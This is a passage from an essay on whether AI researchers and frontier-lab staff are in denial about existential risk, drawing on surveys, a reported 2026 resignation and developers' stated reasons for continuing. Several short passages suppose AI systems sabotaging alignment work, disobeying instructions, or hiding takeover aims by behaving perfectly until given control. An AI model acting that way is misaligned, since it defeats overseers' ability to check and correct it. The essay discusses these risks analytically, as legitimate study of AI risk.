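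O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. Their question about people's greatest worry doesn't support this conclusion, because the answers show little about what else people think could happen. Other answers in the same survey are more informative. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% mentioned existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Most respondents (87%) thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

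Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for what those systems do. This matters for the study of denial because one way to accept a harm and carry on is to assign responsibility for it to someone else. Most of these researchers did not do that, at least in principle.

### What researchers say when asked for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers for probabilities since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the group's October 2023 survey. The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals.

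Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about extinction. The median answer was 5% for the version about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. It was 10% for the version about the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI, even though this cannot be more likely, since loss of control is only one of the ways AI might cause that outcome.

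Answers to the general version and the version about control were similar, even though their medians were 5% and 10%. The share of people who gave at least 10% was 47% for the first and 51% for the second. Many people presumably answered in round numbers, so a small shift was enough to double the median. A version limited to the next hundred years had a median of 5%, and 41% of respondents gave at least 10%. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the results suggest that few respondents had a precise figure in mind.

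All respondents were also asked about the long-run effects of AI that can outperform people at every task. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median probability for the worst outcome was again 5%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

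#### Objections to the probabilities

Critics have attacked both the questions and the sample. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as forecasters when they are not, and left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the wording promotes the idea of an existential threat.

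People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to take part. In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. In that case, if 40% of respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance, the true share among everyone invited would be about 18%, which is less than half the share among respondents but still almost one researcher in five.

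Katja Grace, who runs the survey, replies to such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the organisers paid participants, and 15% of the people they contacted took part. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people had no strong reason to seek out the survey.

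This is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the result, but it makes the result weaker evidence of belief. The questionnaire's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone who has thought that little about the question and writes down 5% is guessing because they were asked for a number. A guess made in a few seconds falls short of the knowledge that Cohen required before calling anyone's behaviour denial, and it would be strange if it had changed how that person felt or worked.

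Grace also criticises the UCL survey. She puts its response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%. The higher figure includes all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, and the lower one matches the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. Either way, more than 90% of those invited did not take part, and the UCL team assumes that the respondents were not perfectly representative.

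#### How old the answers are

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used the 2023 answers to represent the views of AI researchers. Those answers are now three years old, and the UCL answers are more than two. Researchers gave both sets of answers before AI agents began breaking into real companies' computers.

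There are signs that support for slowing AI has grown since 2023. In that year's survey, 35% of respondents said they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, and 39% if it progressed faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Different samples and wording could explain part of the gap.

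### Why both results can be true

The AI Impacts survey helps to reconcile the 3% with the 5%. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh. So the respondents who gave extinction a median probability of 5% agreed with the UCL respondents that misinformation was more pressing.

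This is not inconsistent. Imagine a researcher who thinks that AI-generated misinformation is already doing damage and is certain to do more, and who also thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity. She may well name misinformation when asked what worries her most, and still answer 5% when asked for the probability of extinction. An open question about people's greatest worry leaves out their other worries, while a question about extinction makes them consider something they might never have mentioned.

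The low rank of extinction still needs explaining. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 400 million deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. A researcher who took her own estimate literally and ranked her worries by expected deaths would put extinction first. But most people pay more attention to things that are close, likely and within their power to change, and they may rightly distrust a number they made up a minute ago. A low rank could also be a symptom of implicatory denial, because someone who had stopped thinking about a danger would not name it first. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

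The answers also depend on what counts as a catastrophe and who is answering. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed people who study how computers process language, and 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a disaster this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some of those who disagreed said they would have accepted milder wording. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, covered a much less severe event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of that by 2050 at 62%. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction by AI before 2100, and people with a record of accurate forecasting gave 0.38%.

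### How many researchers know the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, then a fellow at a Cambridge research programme, emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about risk.

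Many of the experts did not know the basic vocabulary of the debate. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. This idea is central to the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous without anyone intending it. Not knowing these terms doesn't by itself discredit the experts, since about 40% of them knew just as little about two standard machine learning concepts. But Field found that the people who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried.

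Field suggests that teaching researchers the concepts would help. This resembles the information-deficit model that Norgaard rejected for climate change, but it is more plausible here, because the Norwegians she studied knew the essential facts and many of these experts did not. Worry could also lead researchers to learn the concepts, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers through his own fellowship programme, so they were bound to know the terms.

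Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a real danger can still be exaggerated, though holding both also lets a person endorse concern in general without feeling much of it. Respondents from industry were the most likely to think the risks overstated, but there were fewer than 20 of them, so this is weak evidence about industry as a whole.

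### The exchange of September 2026

None of these surveys was designed to measure opinion at frontier labs, where most of the evidence comes from what individuals choose to say. They said a lot in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic doing capabilities research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. By September 13 the thread had 169 million views, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

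Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Many executives and senior researchers, he wrote, speak carefully to the press but had told him privately that they were afraid. He also explained why they continue. Many at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions.

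Coxon gave up a good deal of money by leaving Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in the industry, but he had criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

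Two of Coxon's former colleagues supported him within a day. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the probability of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger did not endorse Coxon's timing, since his own estimate runs to about 2036 and Coxon had written of the end of this decade.

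Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, replied at greater length and stressed that he was not speaking for the company. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said existing methods can nudge AI systems toward better behaviour but cannot reliably align them. The plan, as far as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors. Marks also wrote that many staff desperately want to slow down, and he had signed an open letter to that effect in July.

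Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he also set out a plan to keep building, as paddo recounts. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

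### How much the statements prove

Several journalists complained that Coxon had produced no evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting," and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said he was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed only information that was already public. Forlini credited Coxon with giving up his shares and making it easier for others to speak.

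The complaint is fair when judging whether the companies have done something wrong, but it matters less for establishing what their staff believe. Hubinger and Marks confirmed under their own names that they and others at Anthropic think AI could kill everyone, and a leaked email would add little to that. (Some people dismiss all such warnings as marketing, a charge that needs separate treatment.) Documents would help more with Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private than their public statements suggest, because the only evidence for it is his word.

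His description of OpenAI also rests on his impressions, although he had spent most of the three years there. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described AI as entering a scary and uncontrollable phase only days earlier. Coxon wrote about "many" people at OpenAI, so he may still be right about the rest of the staff. But it is hard to judge what colleagues have taken to heart, and Coxon could have made the same mistake as the Livermore weapons scientists, who mistook their colleagues' silence for indifference.

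Marks gave no figures for his claim about senior staff. In the wider field, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. If Marks is right, the labs differ from the wider field, perhaps because senior people there know more about what the newest systems can do, or because the labs' first hires were already worried about AI.

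A more general problem is that all of these people volunteered their views. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, and someone who thought the danger was imaginary would be unlikely to choose that job. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much this kind of selection can matter. People attending a Harvard event about AI risk answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the event began, and their median was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. Selection could also hide worry at the labs, because employees who fear a catastrophe may keep quiet to protect their jobs.

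Nobody appears to have published a survey of a representative sample of lab staff, which would answer much of this question. The closest evidence comes from surveys that compare industry with universities. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share of UCL respondents most worried about existential risk was about the same in both, and AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% in both. But "industry" in these surveys covers every kind of firm that employs AI researchers, and frontier labs are only a small part of it. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers' opinions to become harder to study as more researchers work for companies that favour secrecy.

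### Who could be in implicatory denial

Many AI researchers do not think that AI threatens humanity, so they cannot be ignoring a danger they believe in. Field mentions Yann LeCun, one of the field's most prominent scientists, who puts the probability at effectively zero, and more than a third of Field's own respondents expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own. These people disagree with Hubinger about the facts. Their view would count as literal denial only if the danger were established, as global warming was by the time Norgaard went to Bygdaby. Experts who have studied the danger from AI still give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Some researchers may doubt the risk because doubting it is convenient, but a low estimate alone is not evidence of that.

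Researchers who hadn't thought about the risk until they filled out a questionnaire are not good candidates either, even if they put it at 10%. Others take the risk seriously but work on things like medical imaging or translation that hardly affect how quickly anyone builds superintelligence. Like Cohen's newspaper reader in London, they can do little about the danger, though they could still sign a letter or turn down a job.

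Some people at frontier labs clearly meet the condition of belief. Until he resigned, Coxon worked on making the technology more powerful while believing it could kill everyone. Nobody knows how many of his former colleagues are in the same position, but if Marks is right there are many, including people who run the companies. Hubinger and Marks share the belief, but they have responded by working on safety and warning the public, so it is less obvious that they are ignoring what follows from it. The people Coxon described at OpenAI, who have heard the case for concern but have not taken it to heart, fit the definition best. There is also the least evidence about them, and some may not be convinced.

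## What reasons do AI developers give for continuing?

Coxon wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic kept building AI because they thought nobody else would do it responsibly. Other developers have explained their reasons more fully in private interviews and long public essays. These reasons matter to the question of denial, because a worried engineer shouldn't necessarily quit if there is a good reason to build AI despite the danger.

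### What researchers say off the record

Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, writes about the beliefs of the people who build AI. She told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that she had been talking off the record with researchers from frontier labs, some of them friends. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs, most said they had no idea, because they expected few jobs to be left. Sun said she probably wouldn't build something that she thought would displace millions of jobs and had perhaps a 10% chance of killing everybody, a belief she called not uncommon at the labs. So she asked the researchers why they were doing it, and whether it felt dissonant.

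The more common answer was that AI, if it goes well, will end disease, make goods cheap and free people from demeaning work, and these researchers were willing to take risks to get there. Sun also often heard what she calls techno-determinism, the belief that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does. A worried researcher at Anthropic might reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on without Anthropic, and conclude that they could at least help make a safer product and "might as well get my bag", meaning a share of the money.

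A smaller group did not mind if AI took over from people. One man at a conference told Sun he was more worried that "the monkeys" would still be in charge. Someone who sincerely holds this view does not see human disempowerment as a catastrophe, so he is not in denial about it, however alarming others find his view.

Because the conversations were off the record, researchers could admit to wanting money, or to caring little about humanity's future, without hurting their careers. Sun's interviews are therefore good evidence of which motives exist, but not of how common each one is, because she drew partly on her own social circle and nobody else can check how she grouped the answers. Her *New York Times* essay on AI and jobs involved more than 50 interviews, according to her *notes on AI, labor, and China*, but these included economists and policymakers as well as researchers. Asking people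 whether their work feels dissonant also invites them to justify it, and their justification may not be why they took the job.

*Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80000_Hours, 2026) was recorded on June 4, 2026, before many lab employees publicly asked for a slowdown.

### The reasons at their strongest

#### Benefits

The benefits of AI are most persuasive to people who consider the harm that delay could do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, more people whom AI could have saved will die with each year of delay.

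About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. By this rough calculation, this argument supports hurrying only if another year of preparation would lower the risk by less than about three-quarters of a percentage point. A developer could believe this if they think the danger is tiny or that extra time would not help. It is harder to believe for someone with a p(doom) of 20% who thinks safety research is making progress.

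Some developers think AI is necessary as well as desirable. Goedecke explains in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many of them expect humanity to need superintelligent help to survive in the long term. This is a reason to build superintelligence eventually, but it doesn't determine how soon.

#### Inevitability

Amodei defended a version of the inevitability argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei wrote that the formula for powerful AI was so simple that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. Eight months later he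 wrote that companies must slow down, giving the speed of recent progress as one reason for the change, although he still warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers.

Others reject the premise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation helps to decide which uses of a technology make money. The journalist Karen Hao makes a historical case against inevitability in her book about OpenAI. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, after a scaling effort led by Amodei, a senior researcher at Google urged Google to pool its resources and train one giant model. Google's leaders declined until the success of ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later, and Chinese investors also waited for ChatGPT. If Hao is right, people who thought that another company would soon build such models helped to make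 that true.

The argument is stronger now that several rich companies are competing. But even if someone is certain to build superintelligence, a developer might still affect when they do it and how carefully.

#### Safety research and influence from inside

Some dangers may appear only in the most capable systems. Weak models cannot hide their aims from their developers very well, for instance, so researchers need a strong one to study that behaviour. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky adds that a competitive lab can invent cheap safety measures for its rivals to copy, make them compete for staff who care about safety, and tell the world how its models behave. Karnofsky cofounded the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. He points out that he is not neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president.

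One of Karnofsky's examples of a safety measure that takes few resources is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it toward the kind they prefer. It also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell, so it advanced capabilities as well as safety. The whole argument has this problem, because a lab must keep building stronger models to study them. Karnofsky used to doubt that a company could stay competitive and still put safety first. He thinks Anthropic has managed it so far, but he agreed there was a very strong possibility that competition would eventually absorb nearly all its resources.

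Paul Christiano is an example of someone seeking influence from inside. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, which has the final say over releases of new models. He joined even though he thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on a path to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). He had worked at OpenAI before and later advised the US government on AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation says he is an observer without a vote on the board of the company itself.

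Someone on a committee that can block a release has a strong claim to influence, but an engineer who makes training runs more efficient has a much weaker one, even if the engineer works at the same company and shares Christiano's fears.

Karnofsky's evidence that companies can change comes from campaigns for farm animals. Open Philanthropy funded advocates who asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, and he recalls that ten protesters could be enough to get a pledge. He uses this example to explain why he tries to change companies without waiting for governments. But the protesters did not work for the companies, so the example supports outside pressure at least as well as it supports taking a job at a company.

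#### Money

Brookings reports that standout AI researchers can earn $5 million or more a year, but the people Sun interviewed were often motivated more by fear than by greed. Young people in Silicon Valley half-jokingly warn of a "permanent underclass" with nothing to live on once AI does most of the work, and some want shares in a lab to keep themselves and their children out of it. A friend of Sun's at Berkeley told her that about half the doctoral students in the friend's year had decided to finish early and take jobs at AI labs.

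Providing for one's family is a respectable motive, and some employees plan to give much of the money away. But shares are worthless if AI kills everyone, so money is a reason to prepare for futures in which people survive. It does not justify putting everyone else's lives at risk.

#### The replacement argument

Most of these reasons involve the replacement argument. An engineer can say that someone else would take the job, a lab that a rival would take its place, and a country that another country would. Amodei told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to argue that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies acknowledged that competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone. Fudan University,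 summarizing a proposal for a joint pause, gives the usual explanation that a lab that stopped by itself would fall behind without making the world safer.

The argument is weaker for the most skilled people. In the Brookings article, an accomplished technologist estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but a lab that loses one of them can't easily find another. An ordinary programmer is easier to replace, so their staying also makes less difference.

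In a more dramatic version that Goedecke describes, some researchers expect that the first AI able to improve itself will quickly surpass all the others, and that whoever controls it could stop everyone else's research. On that view, a careful developer has a duty to finish first. But finishing first helps only if the developer can align the system, and Hubinger admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

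Amodei (2026) makes a more hopeful version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all. Part of his answer was that the risk of disaster depends on how people build the technology. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei is surely right that care makes a difference, but he needs to show that careful builders reduce the risk by more than they add to it when they join the race.

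### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith has given the fullest public defence of working at a lab while fearing what it builds. He is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly studying AI risks. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude, and published an essay explaining why.

Carlsmith thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He writes that Anthropic, his new employer, has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

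He also doesn't think that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising one he could find, and working through the details made him more pessimistic. The plan was to get lucky or get AI systems to solve the problem. People would be lucky if aligning superintelligence turned out not to need major scientific advances. Otherwise, they would have to rely on less capable AI systems to make those advances very quickly, while struggling to check the systems' work and not knowing whether some of them were sabotaging it.

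He then says that the most popular reason for continuing, the medical and economic benefits of AI, does not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He suspects this is true even for a selfish person who cares only about the near future, since that person would probably also be better off waiting at least a few years for better safety research. The only justifications he considers viable appeal to the possibility that someone else will build superintelligence anyway.

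Carlsmith would prefer governments and companies to work together to limit everyone's AI development, which he calls capability restraint. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try to build superintelligence yet. But *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that such restraint could concentrate power or let authoritarian governments gain ground.

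After all this, he joined. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading lab can study frightening behaviour in the newest models, set an example for its rivals and support regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He concedes that this comparison could mislead him, because he would also have to imagine what Anthropic's staff would do instead, and he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like. But he doesn't think his decision depends on that conclusion. He knows people who work on safety at institutions he trusts less, and he thinks they are right to be there.

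Carlsmith also raises objections to his own plans. He says most of the danger of misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would do little good. He adds that his joining Anthropic may lead outsiders to trust the company too much, and that his colleagues and shares could distort his judgment.

Carlsmith accepts the danger and says publicly what companies and governments ought to do about it, so his essay is hard to describe as implicatory denial. He disputes only that he himself should stay away from Anthropic. His weakest claim is that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race, because he supports it with a judgment that nobody can check. He says he is wary of counting on the company to do the right thing when that would badly damage its business. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, but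 he doesn't specify what would show that it had come, and he wishes he were more confident that the company would do it. If he concludes that working there is a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave.

### When Holden Karnofsky would stop

Robert Wiblin collected questions online before interviewing Karnofsky in July 2025. The most popular by far was how capable AI would have to become before Anthropic halted its work and called on other labs to do the same. According to Wiblin, Karnofsky believes humanity is handling the arrival of advanced AI about as badly as possible, but still puts the chance of things going well at roughly 50%.

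Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, said that an AI's capability alone would not decide whether he favored a pause. He would see no good reason to pause even an extremely powerful AI if there were a strong enough case that it was not trying to take over the world and would do more good than harm. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would no longer want to be part of the project. In the uncertain cases between these, where an AI might be able to take over and might want to, he would ask what a pause could achieve. Announcing that Anthropic had stopped might frighten governments into regulating AI or persuade other companies to stop too, but they might also laugh at Anthropic and carry on. He thought this political judgment would decide whether to pause in such cases.

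Karnofsky deserves credit for stating real conditions for stopping. But in the same interview he says that an AI planning a takeover might do best to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Such an AI would show no concrete signs of malice, so the most dangerous kind of AI might never meet his clearest condition. Labs would then stay in the grey area, where the decision depends on how their rivals are likely to react.

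Karnofsky also helped to develop responsible scaling policies, in which labs set out the protections they should have before their models become more dangerous. Many people took these as promises to stop unilaterally if the protections were not ready. Karnofsky says they were never meant that way. An escape clause in the original design let a company continue if its competitors were going ahead with equally capable and equally poorly protected models, as long as it was open about doing so.

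### Testing the replacement argument with invented numbers

Carlsmith and Karnofsky both compare what happens if their lab takes part with what happens if it withdraws. Such a comparison can miss the benefit of all labs stopping together. Suppose, using invented figures, that four labs are building advanced AI and each cares only about preventing extinction. Each estimates that the risk is 20% if it takes part and 22% if it withdraws, because the race would then lack its safety work. If all four stopped, the risk would fall to 5%.

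| What the labs do (invented figures) | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| All four continue | 20% |
| One withdraws and three continue | 22% |
| All four stop | 5% |

If a lab can't influence the others, it is right to continue. Continuing leaves the risk at 20%, while withdrawing raises it to 22%, which means 160 million more expected deaths with eight billion people alive. A lab that withdrew to avoid being complicit would be making a terrible mistake. But all four labs reason this way, so they all continue and the risk stays at 20%. If they had all stopped, it would be 5%, with 1.2 billion fewer expected deaths, yet none of them has made an error.

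Axios calls the labs' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. The invented labs' situation is more hopeful. If three of them had already stopped, the fourth would presumably stop too, because continuing alone would push the risk above 5%. Each lab only needs assurance that the others will stop. Real labs also want to win, and a lab that wanted this enough might continue even after its rivals had stopped.

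Each lab's case for continuing is also fragile. If the risk after one lab withdraws is really 19%, not 22%, withdrawing is the safer choice. A lab could easily make this error by underestimating how much its own products push its rivals to hurry. Nobody can estimate such risks to within three percentage points. In the AI Impacts survey, a small change of wording moved the median estimate by five percentage points.

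The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. The risk after withdrawal might be 25%, which would strengthen the case for staying, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to leave. But the people making these estimates have careers, friends and money that depend on the answer, so their errors are more likely to favour staying. The popular claim that any replacement would be less careful is also suspect, because if every lab says the others are less careful, at most one of them can be right.

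Karnofsky's main objection is that real labs do not reason alike. He thinks many people in the industry don't believe in the danger or don't care about it, and would celebrate if Anthropic dropped out. He would expect only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry. If he is right, the careful labs can't reach the 5% in the example, and the comparison that matters is between 20% and 22%.

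The evidence has moved somewhat against him since then. He said he would be very surprised if Elon Musk secretly wanted to slow down, but Karpf reports that both Musk and Altman responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common. It is easy to express support, and these statements are not evidence about laboratories in China. But a lab can no longer assume that its American rivals would refuse to slow down, and it can keep building while offering to stop if they stop too.

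### Reasons and moral disengagement

These reasons would also work as excuses. Bandura identified eight mechanisms of moral disengagement, and several closely match what AI developers say. In moral justification, people present a harmful act as serving a worthy purpose, such as curing disease or making AI safe from inside a lab. In advantageous comparison, they compare the act with something worse, such as a reckless rival or an AI controlled by a dictator. They displace responsibility when they attribute their conduct to an authority or to outside forces, which they can do if they believe AI is inevitable. They diffuse responsibility when so many people share a task that nobody feels answerable for the result. They can also minimize the consequences, for example by saying that one engineer hardly affects the race.

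Three mechanisms fit less well. Euphemistic labelling means giving an act a milder name, which is more a way of talking than a reason. Dehumanization means treating victims as less than human. The man who spoke of "monkeys" came close to this, though he may have been showing off. Attribution of blame means holding victims responsible for their own suffering, and none of the reasons above does that.

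Money does not belong on the list, because an engineer who admits to staying for the pay has not reconciled the work with a moral standard. The same is true of the Los Alamos scientists who told Rotblat they feared for their careers.

In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) looked for such justifications among 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents ranked six considerations in choosing a job, and on average pay came first and ethical concerns last. They also rated their concern about working for companies that supplied the military, exploited workers, harmed the environment, invaded privacy or damaged people's mental health. When asked to explain their level of concern, 18% gave answers that the researchers classed as moral disengagement, the most common type. One respondent, for instance, reported having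 nothing to hide and saw little harm in companies collecting data on millions of people.

Some of the survey's respondents had applied to a company involved in something that concerned them. When confronted with this, only 55% said they were now less likely to apply there. A common explanation among the rest was that someone else would take the job if they didn't. One student wrote that the company would otherwise hire someone cheaper from India, who would do worse work.

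The students also underestimated their peers' concern. Among those near or just past graduation, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violated privacy, but they guessed that only 1% of their field felt the same. The weapons scientists Gusterson studied made a similar mistake about their colleagues. The students who responded may have cared more about ethics than those who didn't, which would explain part of the gap.

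The survey was small, its participants were volunteers, and it did not cover human extinction. It suggests that people about to enter the industry already use some of these justifications for lesser harms, but it can't show how often lab researchers use them for a greater harm. The 18% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They could recognize that an answer reduced the student's responsibility, but this did not tell them whether the answer was false.

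Bandura's mechanisms also describe what an argument does for the person who uses it, so a sound argument can fit them. Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to protect the world from something worse than an Allied bomb, which was both a moral justification and an advantageous comparison. It was also a sound reason while Germany might have been building a bomb. A true argument can still serve as an excuse for someone who would have taken the job anyway. Carlsmith's example of a bad justification for building superintelligence is that other people will build it anyway and "I want to be part of the action." He himself relies on the premise that others will build it anyway.

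## How do AI developers talk about the danger?

Staff at frontier labs keep discussing the dangers of their work, unlike the people of Bygdaby, who remarked on the strange weather and then dropped the subject of climate change. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with AI researchers about the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. All the participants from frontier companies reported regular discussions of this possibility at work. They said the companies encouraged these discussions, and one was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves.

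University researchers in the same study described a silence closer to Bygdaby's. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all, and another participant suggested that people who raised it in an academic setting could lose their funding. But the researchers also said that decades of unfulfilled promises about AI had made universities sceptical, so the silence there may reflect doubt more than avoidance.

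The labs are clearly not silent about the danger itself. Silence mattered in Bygdaby because it kept a known fact from affecting anything else. Talk could have the same effect if it became a routine that changed nothing, but it could also remind people why they need to be careful.

### Anthropic in 2023 and 2026

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, spent several weeks at Anthropic in 2023, when it had 160 employees and was about to release the chatbot Claude 2. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023) writes that he thought he might hear about AI tutors and cures for diseases, but the staff were more interested in scaring him. He felt like a food writer at a new restaurant where the kitchen staff would talk only about food poisoning.

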